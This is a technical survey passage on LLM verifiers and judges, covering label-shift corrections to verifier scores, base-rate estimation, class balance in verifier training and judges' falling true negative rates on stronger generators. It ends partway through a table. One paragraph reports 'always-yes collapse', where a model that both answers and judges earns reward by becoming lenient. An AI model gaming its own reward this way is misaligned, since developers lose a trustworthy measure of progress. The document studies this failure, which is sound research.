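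Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, tested the correction on small neural networks they had trained on balanced classes. On artificial data with 90% of test cases in one class, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.0% when they used the true class shares. On real medical data with a 20/80 split, it rose from 67.4% to 78.3% for diabetes and from 91.3% to 92.6% for breast cancer. The gain was small where the classifier was already good, as one would expect, since the base rate rarely changes a prediction when the evidence is strong.

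Multiplying all the odds by 21 doesn't change their order, so best-of-N selection picks the same candidate with or without the correction. The correction does affect decisions that compare a score with a fixed number. After the shift, an answer with an uncorrected score of 0.045 is as likely to be right as wrong, so a threshold of 0.5 rejects many answers that are probably correct.

Correcting the scores can change the order of answers that need different multipliers. Suppose the new generator's success rate rises from 50% to 95% on an easy problem and from 10% to 20% on a hard one. The multipliers are 19 and 2.25, so an easy-problem answer moves from 0.5 to 0.95, while a hard-problem answer moves from 0.6 to only 0.77. This matters when someone pools answers across problems, for example to choose which ones to send to a human reviewer. It also matters within a single problem if the candidates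 come from two generators. In the earlier example, an answer from the new generator scored 0.2 is corrected to 0.84, so it should rank above an answer from the old generator scored 0.8.

Voting is another exception, because it adds scores together. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) add up the verifier's scores for the candidates that reached each answer, plus 0.15 per candidate, and choose the answer with the highest total. Suppose two candidates reach one answer with scores of 0.2 each and a third reaches a different answer with 0.7 (invented figures). The single candidate wins, 0.85 to 0.70. If each score's odds are multiplied by 21, the pair wins, 1.98 to 1.13. Their system also declines to answer when the winning answer's average score is below 0.20. At a base rate of 90%, an answer with an uncorrected score of 0.15 has a 79% chance of being right, but the system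 would withhold it.

### Estimating the new base rate without labels

The correction needs the new base rate. On problems with an answer key, a developer can simply count, but verifiers are most useful where no key exists. The share of answers that the verifier accepts, $a$, provides an estimate. Accepted answers are either correct ones that it recognises or incorrect ones that it misses, so

$$a = \pi'\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi')(1-\mathrm{TNR}), \qquad \pi' = \frac{a - (1-\mathrm{TNR})}{\mathrm{TPR}+\mathrm{TNR}-1}.$$

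The verifier's true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) come from labelled solutions by the old generator. The example verifier accepts 83% of the stronger generator's answers. Subtracting the false positive rate (1 − TNR = 0.20) and dividing by TPR + TNR − 1 = 0.70 recovers the stronger generator's accuracy, (0.83 − 0.20)/0.70 = 90%.

Saerens and colleagues described this as the standard procedure at the time, and Lipton and colleagues later proved that it converges to the right answer and bounded its error for any number of classes. The verifier can be biased or uncalibrated as long as it accepts correct and incorrect answers at different rates. If the two rates are close, the denominator is near zero and small errors in $a$ become large errors in the estimate. With 1,000 unlabelled answers, the standard error of the estimate is about 1.7 percentage points for the example verifier.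 For a verifier whose TPR and TNR sum to only 1.1, it would be around 12 to 16 points.

Saerens and colleagues proposed a second method, which uses the scores themselves. It starts with the old base rate, corrects every score on the new answers, takes the average of the corrected scores as the new base rate, and repeats until the base rate stops changing. This is an instance of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, and it finds the base rate that makes the new data most likely. On the artificial data, where the true share was 90%, EM gave 85.6% and the acceptance-rate method 80.9%. Saerens and colleagues attributed the pull towards 50% to the balanced training set. Estimating TPR and TNR on the training data, where a network usually looks better than it is, may also have contributed.

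EM depends more on the quality of the scores. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes both methods as the state of the art for correcting a finished classifier, but notes that EM needs complete calibration to converge to the true shares. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) reports that results are poor, and sometimes harmful, when calibration leaves a systematic bias in the scores. However, EM works under a slightly weaker assumption. According to *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017), it also finds the true shares when correct and incorrect cases both change in appearance, provided that the ratio between their densities at each point stays the same. For example, a new generator could write some kinds of solution more often, as long as each kind remained as strong evidence of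 correctness as before.

Both methods fail if the new generator's mistakes are harder to catch. Suppose the true base rate is 90% but the TNR has dropped from 0.8 to 0.3. The verifier now accepts 0.81 + 0.07 = 88% of answers. A developer who still assumes a TNR of 0.8 would estimate the base rate as (0.88 − 0.20)/0.70, or 97%, and conclude that over 99% of the accepted answers are correct. The real figure is 92%. Correcting the scores with this estimate multiplies the odds by 79 instead of 21, which makes the verifier more lenient when it is already missing more errors.

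The error is much larger if the generator hasn't improved. With a base rate still at 30% and a TNR of 0.3, the verifier accepts 76% of answers and the estimate is 80%. Unlabelled answers alone can't reveal the mistake, since a single acceptance rate can't determine the base rate, the TPR and the TNR together. The statistical test that Lipton and colleagues built on the same idea detects a change in the predictions, but it assumes label shift. An estimate above 100% would be a warning sign, but neither of these examples produces one. The concern is practical because Zhou and colleagues found that TNR falls substantially as generators get stronger.

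Labelling a few answers solves the problem with less work than one might expect. Checking 200 random answers from the new generator by hand gives a base rate of 90% with a standard error of about 2 points. This is nearly as precise as the estimate from 1,000 unlabelled answers, and it requires no assumption about the verifier. The new TNR is harder to measure because only about 20 of the 200 answers will be wrong, so a TNR of 0.8 would have a standard error of 9 points. As the generator improves, wrong answers become rarer, and measuring the TNR to the same precision takes more labels.

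### Longer solutions change the labels too

The base rate of error-free solutions depends on their length. If a generator makes an error at each step with probability $e$, independently of the other steps, the chance that an $n$-step solution has no errors is $(1-e)^n$. With $e$ at 5%, that is 60% for ten steps and 13% for forty. Halving the error rate to 2.5% raises the forty-step figure to only 36%. A newer generator can therefore make fewer errors per step than its predecessor and still produce a lower share of error-free solutions, if its solutions are much longer.

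Step labels shift as well under the rule that Uesato and colleagues used, where every step from the first major mistake onwards counts as incorrect. The expected share of steps with a "correct" label is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(1-e)^k = \frac{(1-e)\left(1-(1-e)^n\right)}{ne}.$$

If each step has a 5% chance of introducing the first mistake, on average 76% of the steps in a ten-step solution come before any mistake, compared with 41% in a forty-step solution. A process reward model (PRM) trained on short solutions would therefore start with much too high an estimate of how often the later steps of long solutions are correct. The chance that a step contains the first mistake, given that all earlier steps are correct, is 5% at any length, and a developer can keep this rate stable in the training data by using only the steps up to and including the first error. This is harder with real generators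 because some go back and repair their mistakes, and the steps after a repair shouldn't be labeled "incorrect".

Length also breaks the assumption that TPR and TNR are constant. Suppose a PRM accepts each sound step 99% of the time and each faulty step 20% of the time, and a solution passes only if every step does. A clean solution passes 90% of the time with ten steps but 67% of the time with forty. A solution with one faulty step fails 82% of the time with ten steps and 86% with forty, if the PRM accepts each of the other steps 99% of the time. The PRM judges individual steps equally well in both cases, but with forty steps its TPR on whole solutions is 23 points lower and its TNR is slightly higher. Multiplying step scores and applying a fixed threshold causes the same problem. For longer solutions, the estimate from the acceptance rate would be too low unless the developer measured TPR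 and TNR on solutions of similar length.

### Balanced and natural ratios in training data

Developers can train a verifier on the generator's correct and incorrect answers in the proportions in which they occur, or on equal numbers of each. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) took the balanced approach, as Zhang and colleagues did. It sampled four solutions to each of 7,500 training problems from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had GPT-4o write checks of them, discarded checks that reached the wrong verdict and balanced the rest. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) instead stresses matching the conditions of use. Its training set contains 16 responses per problem, sampled the same way as at inference time. Unless such a set is later rebalanced, the verifier's scores will reflect the generator's own success rate.

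For a verifier trained with the log loss, the ratio of positive to negative training examples shouldn't matter much in theory. Changing it adds a constant to the log odds of every score, which the odds correction can remove. In practice, users often skip the correction and keep a threshold of 0.5. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (2026), which trains verifiers for AI-generated images, attributes one verifier's trouble rejecting bad images to a training set with about 63% positive examples. Replacing the plain loss with focal loss improved the overall result by 3.7%. But focal loss also gives less weight to examples the model already classifies well, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the ratio alone.

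The ratio matters much more when developers train a generative verifier by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. If a share $q$ of the training answers are correct, the expected reward is

$$q\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-q)\,\mathrm{TNR}.$$

A verifier that always answers "incorrect" earns an average reward of $1-q$, where $q$ is the share of answers that are correct. When 75% of answers are incorrect, that is 0.75, while a verifier with a TPR of 0.70 and a TNR of 0.75 earns 0.74. Early in training, always answering "incorrect" therefore earns more than judging moderately well. Yang and colleagues saw this with a training set that was about 75% incorrect. Their verifier quickly moved towards answering "False" to everything, and sampling the two classes 1:1 fixed the problem.

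When correct and incorrect answers are equally common, the expected reward becomes $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(\mathrm{TPR}+\mathrm{TNR}-1)$. A verifier that always gives the same verdict earns exactly 0.5, and it can earn more only by accepting correct answers more often than incorrect ones. *CoVerRL* (2026) makes a related theoretical argument that balancing amounts to implicit preference optimisation, in which the model learns to favour a correct answer over an incorrect one.

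*RL Tango* (2025), which alternates between training a generator and a verifier, reports the same collapse early on, while the generator is still wrong most of the time. To counter it, the method keeps all the data and weights each answer by the inverse square root of its class's size. This only partly corrects the imbalance. If 90 of 100 answers are incorrect, each correct answer gets three times the weight of an incorrect one, but the incorrect answers still carry three quarters of the total. The weights follow a moving average, so they can reverse if the generator becomes mostly right and "correct" becomes the verifier's easy verdict.

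Because of this reversal, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebalance at every step in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They train a model to judge its own answers, which are mostly incorrect at first and mostly correct later, and they put equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers in each batch. Once the model gets more than half its answers right, balancing leaves fewer usable answers as accuracy rises. Out of 1,000 answers, a developer can build a balanced set of 600 when 30% are correct, but only 200 at 90% and 40 at 98%. Chen and colleagues sample 1,024 answers for each batch of 128, so they would run short of incorrect ones once the model got more than about 94% right.

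Their results also suggest that a policy's ability to verify solutions doesn't improve as much as its ability to solve problems. They had models judge solutions written by a separate generator, before and after ordinary training to solve problems. Accuracy stayed at about 46% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 60% to 55% for one with 3 billion and rose from 64% to 69% for one with 7 billion. These are plain accuracies, so some of the changes could come from a model accepting answers more or less readily.

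Very few studies from 2025 or 2026 deliberately vary the class ratio. The comparison by Yang and colleagues covers two ratios and one training set, and it focuses on avoiding collapse, so it doesn't show which ratio would carry over best to a generator with a different base rate. There is also little evidence on calibration as a policy improves. Gupta and Joshi found that almost all published error rates for verifiers come from fixed sets of outputs. They recommend that researchers report false positive and false negative rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, which would show whether label shift is a fair description.

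Balancing doesn't prevent every collapse into a single verdict. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes "always-yes collapse", which occurs when one model both generates the answers and supplies the verdicts that reward them. Because both roles share parameters, training can raise the reward by improving the answers or by making the verdicts more lenient, and the reward alone doesn't show which happened. A developer who estimated the base rate from the acceptance rate could mistake this leniency for progress. For the example verifier, accepting everything would produce an impossible estimate of 114%, but a partial drift towards "yes" would produce a believable one.

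## Prompted judges tested on weak and strong generators

The label-shift corrections assume that a verifier's TPR and TNR stay the same when the generator changes. Prompted judges are a good test of this assumption because they haven't been trained as verifiers on any generator's solutions. If they do worse on a stronger generator, outdated verifier training data can't be the reason.

### Fifteen models judging one another

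Zhou and colleagues ran this test with 14 open models from the Qwen (Alibaba), Llama (Meta), Gemma (Google) and Mistral families, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o. The open models had between 2 and 72 billion parameters (the number at the end of names such as Qwen2.5-72B). Each model wrote solutions and judged the solutions from all 15. The test used 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions on reasoning in ordinary language.

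Each model wrote 64 solutions per problem. Zhou and colleagues graded these against the answer key and picked eight, half of them correct where possible. A judge received the problem and one solution, but not the key, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".

Comparing generators directly would be misleading because a weak model makes mistakes on all kinds of problems, while a strong model's mistakes come mostly from hard ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore computed TNR only on problems where all 15 models had written at least one incorrect solution, and TPR only on problems where all 15 had written at least one correct one. They drew one such solution per model for each problem and averaged the results over eight random draws.

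TPR was mostly above 0.7 and approached 1 for the strongest generators, but TNR fell substantially as generators got stronger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The pattern held in all three subject areas and for nearly all judges. With a TNR of 0.17, even a judge that accepted every correct solution would have a balanced accuracy of only 0.585.

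Errors in the answer keys could exaggerate this fall, but they are unlikely to be the main cause. If a key is wrong, every solution that reaches the true answer is marked incorrect, so the problem easily passes the filter. A judge that rightly accepts such a solution from a strong model is then counted as wrong. But if the judge still rejected 68% of Qwen3-32B's real mistakes and accepted 95% of its correct solutions, about 81% of the solutions marked incorrect would have to be correct to bring the measured TNR down to 0.17.

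### Which mistakes get past the judge

One problem in the study is to find the probability that two people, each choosing at random from the first six primes, pick numbers with an even sum. The only even prime is 2, so the sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick odd primes, which gives 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then added the odd-sum case to the total and got a probability of 1. As judge, Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, worked out 13/18 and rejected the solution. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2 and got 25/36, and every later step followed from that mistake. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution, even though it had solved the problem correctly when checking Llama's.

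Zhou and colleagues conclude that weak generators make surface errors, while strong ones make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. To test this on a larger scale, they had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 incorrect solutions for self-contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers. They told it in the prompts that the solutions were wrong and to look only for these errors. Surface errors became less frequent as the generators got stronger.

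This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it. GPT-4.1-mini is also a prompted judge, so it might miss errors in fluent solutions as the other judges do. The generators also differ in many ways besides their surface errors. A more direct test would take incorrect solutions from a single generator and check whether judges reject the ones with surface errors more often.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines judges of ARC puzzles, in which a solver must infer the rule that transforms one grid into another. In 89–100% of false acceptances, the judge adopted the proposed rule and reworked the proposer's own examples without checking the rule against the held-out grid.

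In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), judges passed 78–99% of solutions from which the researchers had deleted a required computational step. The largest judge, with 26 billion parameters, flagged 29.3% of solutions with an invented fact, 4.7% of those with a deleted step, and 2.0% of intact solutions. Noticing a missing step requires reconstructing the derivation, whereas an invented fact appears in the text. GPT-4o's forgotten case is also an omission, but it occurred naturally.

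### Stronger judges and longer reasoning

Zhou and colleagues found that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. This works less well on hard problems, where the judge's own answer is more likely to be wrong. The true positive rate (TPR) was therefore lower on hard problems, and 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrong rejections in the hard set included a mistake in its own solution. The true negative rate (TNR) did not vary consistently with difficulty.

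A judge that solves the question itself and compares answers can do worse than chance. If a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one, it rejects every correct answer. It rejects a wrong answer only when the generator chose the other wrong option, which happens about half the time. Its TPR is therefore 0 and its TNR about 0.5, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.25. Zhou and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why balanced accuracy fell below 0.5 on hard language-reasoning questions.

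Models that solve more problems are generally better judges, but on hard mathematics problems balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65 even as the judges became more capable. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, yet their balanced accuracy on those problems differed by about 0.1. Being able to solve a problem is evidently not enough to catch a subtle mistake in another solution to it.

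Zhou and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, where they reason at length before giving a verdict. Their TNR still fell as generators got stronger, but to middling values, while the other judges' TNR fell to low ones, so longer reasoning seems to help. Unlike those judges, the thinking models also caught more errors on easier problems. Qwen3-235B, more than three times the size of the largest open model in the main experiment, showed the same decline in mathematics. So did Qwen2.5-72B with two other prompts, one asking it to check the solution step by step and the other telling it to solve the problem first.

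*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small open models were at most about 10% behind frontier models in balanced accuracy, but were more likely to accept flawed proofs and less consistent when judging the same proof again. The study compares judges, so it doesn't show how either group would perform on proofs from stronger generators.

### What this means for filtering candidates

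A developer can filter a generator's solutions by keeping only those that the judge accepts and choosing one at random. The resulting accuracy is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o as the judge on 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, which the 15 models solved 70–80% of the time on average. Filtering cut Gemma2-27B's accuracy lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5, a 75.7% reduction. Across all problems in each subject area, filtering usually closed 30–50% of the gap between weaker and stronger generators.

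An example with invented accuracies shows why a weak generator gains more from filtering. Suppose a weak generator gets 50% of answers right, and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.68 on its solutions. Filtering raises its accuracy to 74%, a gain of 24 points. A strong generator gets 80% right, and the judge has a TPR of 0.98 and a TNR of 0.17. Filtering raises its accuracy to 82.5%, but it would have reached 92% if TNR had stayed at 0.68. Roughly half of the difference in gains is because the strong generator has fewer errors to remove, and the rest is because the judge misses a larger share of them.

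Using a better judge also helps less when the generator is strong. Zhou and colleagues found that the gap between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B as judges narrowed as generators improved, and that filtering a strong generator's solutions gained at most about 10 points with either judge.

### Judges from the same family

Prompted judges have no verifier training, but they still resemble some generators more than others. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and compared how well they judged their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models in other families. Their main measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the generator's accuracy. It equals the accuracy a developer would gain by resampling until the judge accepted a solution, with no limit on attempts.

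Gains were smallest when models judged their own solutions and largest when they judged solutions from other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues also compared models' solutions using numerical representations of the text, and found that judges accepted more wrong solutions from generators whose solutions resembled their own.

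These averages don't separate the effect of a generator's family from the effect of its strength. The generators in a Qwen3 judge's own family are mostly strong, while the other families include much weaker models, whose mistakes are probably easier to catch. Some of the apparent advantage of cross-family judging could therefore be the effect that Zhou and colleagues found. The family labels are also imprecise, since the "DeepSeek" models in the study are Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

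Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *Verification Mirage*. Six models that process both images and text judged their own and one another's wrong answers to medical questions, without being told who wrote them. The analysis allowed for some judges being more lenient and some generators' errors being easier to accept. All six judges still favoured their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. A judge that accepted half of other models' comparable errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own. The reason may be that models tend to repeat their mistakes. When they answered a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, the new answer matched it or was compatible with it 79.0% of the time.

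The evidence that judges favour other members of their family is weaker. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges of medical answers ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, and that hiding the author's identity removed only about 8% of this bias. The bias was about as large when measured across whole families, but that measurement includes each judge's own answers. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant family preference for any of three generators after subtracting the scores of humans and outside judges. Both papers study rankings or quality scores, and verdicts on correctness could behave differently.

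Recent frontier models make different mistakes as judges. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. But *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a third of the wrong answers on 500 mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight judges. Using a judge from a different model family than the generator should help with errors the two would otherwise share, but not much with errors that most models overlook.

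### Harder errors or a more lenient judge

Zhou and colleagues observed the judge's true negative rate fall and its true positive rate rise, which may mean that the judge had become more willing to accept any solution. Iyengar confirms that false acceptances increase with generator strength on three coding benchmarks, but attributes the increase to threshold calibration when the verifier outputs a score. A fixed threshold lets more wrong solutions through as the generator gets stronger, and a developer can reset it.

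A standard model from signal detection theory shows how much this matters. It assumes that the judge's internal scores for correct and incorrect solutions follow two normal distributions with equal spread. The distance between their means, in standard deviations, is

$$d' = z(\mathrm{TPR}) + z(\mathrm{TNR}),$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B had a TPR of 0.85 on the weak generator and 0.99 on the strong one (invented figures). With the measured TNRs of 0.68 and 0.17, $d'$ would be 1.5 and 1.4, so nearly all of the drop in TNR would come from leniency. If the second TPR were 0.95 instead, $d'$ would fall to 0.7, and the judge would be much worse at telling the solutions apart.

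Zhou and colleagues collected one yes-or-no verdict per solution, so there is no score to re-threshold. Sampling several verdicts per solution and using the share of acceptances as a score would help distinguish the two explanations. Only a loss of separation between correct and incorrect solutions would hurt best-of-N selection, which uses no threshold.

The other main limit is the age of the models. The strongest open generator in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, dates from 2025, and the Gemma2 models and GPT-4o date from 2024. Later work often builds on the result without repeating the experiment. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), for example, takes the result as a premise and argues that developers should measure false acceptance on the generator's own errors, not on synthetic or third-party ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares wrong answers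 from a 1.5-billion-parameter model with those from frontier-lab models, but cautions that the difference can't be attributed specifically to generator capability, because the answer pools and the stage of the protocol also differed. Its generators don't include the strongest models available at the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.

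## Verifiers trained on one generator and tested on another

A trained verifier may be less accurate on a new generator because its training data is out of date, or because stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch, as they are even for prompted judges. To separate these causes, Singh and colleagues trained some verifiers on the outputs of older generators and others on the outputs of newer ones, and tested each on both.

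### The shelf-life experiment

The main experiment uses DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. Nine open models answered each problem 20 times. Four of them, including Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, got 17–26% of their answers right. The other five, including Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, got 42–50%. Singh and colleagues use the weak group to stand for older generators and the strong group for newer ones.

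The judges in this study compare pairs of answers from the same generator. Exactly one answer in each pair is correct, however good the generator is, which rules out label shift. Judges also can't be lenient, because they can't accept both answers. A judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the correct answer in both orders, so flipping a coin scores 25% and always picking the first answer scores 0%.

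Singh and colleagues trained three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B) as judges, using several explanations and verdicts that GPT-4o wrote for each pair. They compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to reproduce explanations that ended in the right verdict. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer those explanations over ones that ended in the wrong verdict. The third method optimises both objectives at once.

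Each combination of judge and recipe has two versions, one trained on 70,000 pairs of weak answers and the other on 70,000 pairs of strong answers. The two training sets cover the same problems, so differences in problem difficulty can't explain the results. No judge trained on answers from its own underlying model. The main test sets contain 2,500 pairs of each kind, on problems not used in training.

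This gives four accuracies for every judge and recipe. In $A_{ws}$, for example, the first letter means that the judge trained on weak answers and the second that it was judging strong ones. The results on DeepScaleR, in percent, were:

| Judge and recipe | $A_{ww}$ | $A_{ws}$ | $A_{ss}$ | $A_{sw}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 44.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 40.9 | 39.6 |
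| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 | 57.6 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 43.9 | 42.6 |
| Ministral-8B, DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 59.2 | 57.2 |
| Ministral-8B, both | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 58.8 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 45.9 |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 69.7 | 66.3 |
| Mistral-24B, both | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 | 68.5 |

Singh and colleagues define four measures from these accuracies. The differences below come from the unrounded figures.

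FutureProof, $A_{ws}-A_{ww}$, is the change in a weak-trained judge's accuracy when it moves from weak answers to strong ones. It is negative in all nine rows, with losses from 0.9 to 6.2 points and an average loss of 3.6. RefreshAdvantage, $A_{ss}-A_{ws}$, is the gain in accuracy on strong answers from training on strong answers instead of weak ones. It is positive in all nine rows, from 0.3 to 7.6 points, and averages 4.1. With 2,500 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so the smallest differences could be noise.

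BackCompatibility, $A_{sw}-A_{ww}$, compares the strong-trained and weak-trained judges on weak answers. It ranges from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1, and the average is a loss of 1.1. Replacing the weak-trained judge with the strong-trained one therefore loses little accuracy, even if some older generators remain in use. CompatibilityShift, $A_{sw}-A_{ss}$, compares the strong-trained judge's accuracy on weak answers with its accuracy on strong ones. In eight of nine rows, the judge does worse on weak answers, by 1.3 to 3.4 points, which suggests that a judge does best on the kind of answers it trained on.

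Singh and colleagues also conclude that larger judges gain more from retraining with DPO, citing gains of 7.6 points for Mistral-24B and 4.3 for the smaller Ministral-8B. Their accuracy table doesn't support this. In the table, Mistral-24B gains 4.4 points under DPO, about the same as Ministral-8B, and the 7.6-point gain is for Ministral-8B under the combined recipe.

Changing the generator had a smaller effect on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. The weak generators answered 34–43% of the questions correctly and the strong ones 56–69%. Judges trained on the weak generators lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on answers from the strong ones, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. Singh and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the subject and is smaller for knowledge questions than for long mathematical derivations.

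### Harder errors and mismatched training

The loss on strong answers splits into two parts:

$$A_{ws}-A_{ww} = (A_{ss}-A_{ww}) - (A_{ss}-A_{ws}).$$

The first bracket compares two judges, each tested on the kind of answers it trained on. If errors in strong answers are harder to detect, the strong-trained judge should do worse even with up-to-date training, and this bracket will be negative. The second bracket is RefreshAdvantage, the part of the loss that comes from training on a different kind of answer from the one being judged.

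For Mistral-24B with DPO, the total change is −3.2 points. The first bracket is +1.2, because the strong-trained judge scores 69.7% on strong answers and the weak-trained judge scores 68.6% on weak answers. The second bracket, which is subtracted, is 4.4. On this calculation, the loss comes entirely from mismatched training and not from harder errors. The averages over all nine rows are similar, with +0.5 and −4.1 adding up to a change of −3.6.

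This split probably gives mismatch too much of the blame, because the two judges in the first bracket differ in their training data as well as their test answers. Strong answers may simply be better training material, and that would hide any extra difficulty in judging them. The fourth accuracy, $A_{sw}$, makes it possible to separate the two effects by averaging over both judges:

$$D = \tfrac12\left[(A_{ws}-A_{ww})+(A_{ss}-A_{sw})\right], \qquad M = \tfrac12\left[(A_{ww}+A_{ss})-(A_{ws}+A_{sw})\right].$$

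$D$ is how much better the two judges do, on average, on strong answers than on weak ones. $M$ is the average advantage of training on the same kind of answers as the test. The loss is $A_{ws}-A_{ww} = D - M$. For Mistral-24B with DPO, $D$ is 0.1 and $M$ is 3.3. Over the nine rows, $D$ averages −1.0 and $M$ 2.6, so about 70% of the average loss comes from mismatch. $M$ is positive in every row but averages only about one point on MMLU-Pro.

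Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B scored 3.0, 4.7 and 2.7 points lower on strong answers than on weak ones. The weak-trained judges lost about as much, which is evidence against outdated verifier training as the cause of their drop. However, the untrained judges were already close to the 25% expected from guessing (Llama-3.1-8B scored 27.8% on strong answers), which limits how far they could fall.

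The difficulty of an error may depend on the judge's training, which would reconcile these results. Strong answers may contain errors that an untrained judge tends to miss but can learn to find by training on strong answers. Training on weak answers would teach it less about these errors but wouldn't make it worse at finding them. If so, "harder errors" and "outdated training" partly describe the same problem, and RefreshAdvantage is more useful to a developer because it measures how much new data would help.

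The untrained judges' losses also suggest that leniency doesn't fully explain the fall in TNR that Zhou and colleagues found, because leniency can't lower accuracy on pairs. But the loss here is small, and the generators are different.

### How much an old judge is still worth

A judge trained on weak answers is still much better at judging strong answers than an untrained one. On strong answers, Mistral-24B scored 38.0% untrained, 65.4% after DPO on weak answers and 69.7% after DPO on strong answers. Training on weak answers therefore gave 86% of the improvement from training on strong answers. This share is between 76% and 98% in eight of the nine rows, and 47% in the other, Llama-3.1-8B with DPO.

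Switching to new problems can lower a judge's score more than switching to a new generator. Singh and colleagues also tested each judge on fresh answers to problems from its training set. Mistral-24B, trained on strong answers with the combined recipe, scored 81.3% on these and 71.1% on new problems. Seventeen of the 18 fine-tuned judges did worse on new problems, while the untrained judges did about equally well on both sets. The fine-tuned judges had apparently learned something about the training problems, perhaps including their answers.

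The weak-trained version of the same judge scored 71.9% on strong answers to its training problems, but only 65.2% on strong answers to new problems. A developer who tested an old verifier by running its training problems through a new generator would therefore overestimate its accuracy on new problems.

A developer might hope to save work by training the old judge a little further. Singh and colleagues took the DPO judges that had trained on weak answers and gave them one more pass over the strong ones, about 1,000 training steps compared with 2,800 for a judge trained from scratch. They report that this nearly eliminated the advantage of full retraining for two of the three judges. Their accuracies on new problems are less encouraging:

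| Judge (DPO), accuracy on strong answers | Trained on weak answers | Trained further on strong answers | Trained from scratch on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

The extra pass recovered 47% of the retraining gain for Llama-3.1-8B, none for Ministral-8B and 16% for Mistral-24B. On problems from the training set it recovered 32–47%, so some of what the judges learned seems to have been specific to those problems. These figures are for the setting featured in Singh and colleagues' main results, which keeps the judge close to its starting point. With a looser setting, Llama-3.1-8B improved to 38.4%, but the other two judges became less accurate on strong answers than they were without the extra pass. A longer run or a mixture of old and new answers might do better, but the study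 tried only one extra pass.

The change of generator in this study is also fairly small. Gemma-3-12B is a successor to Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.3-70B to Llama-3.1-8B, so most of the strong answers come from the same model families as the weak ones. The strong generators still got half or more of the mathematics problems wrong, and none of them is a reasoning model that writes a long chain of thought before answering. The losses could be larger when judging answers from a current frontier model, but the study doesn't show by how much.

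### Wrong programs from unfamiliar sources

In code repair, a verifier can be a test that an agent writes after it receives a bug report and edits the program. The test should fail if the bug is still there. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained a 30-billion-parameter coding model to write both the repair and the test. During reinforcement learning, the model earned credit when its test failed on wrong programs. Some were altered versions of the model's own repair, made by fixed rules, such as shifting a boundary value, or by a separate language model. Others were wrong repairs from the model's other attempts at the same bug.

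They then measured the share of wrong programs that the tests rejected, using four sources that were progressively further from the training examples:

| Source of the wrong programs | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of alteration used in training | 72% | 80% | 91% |
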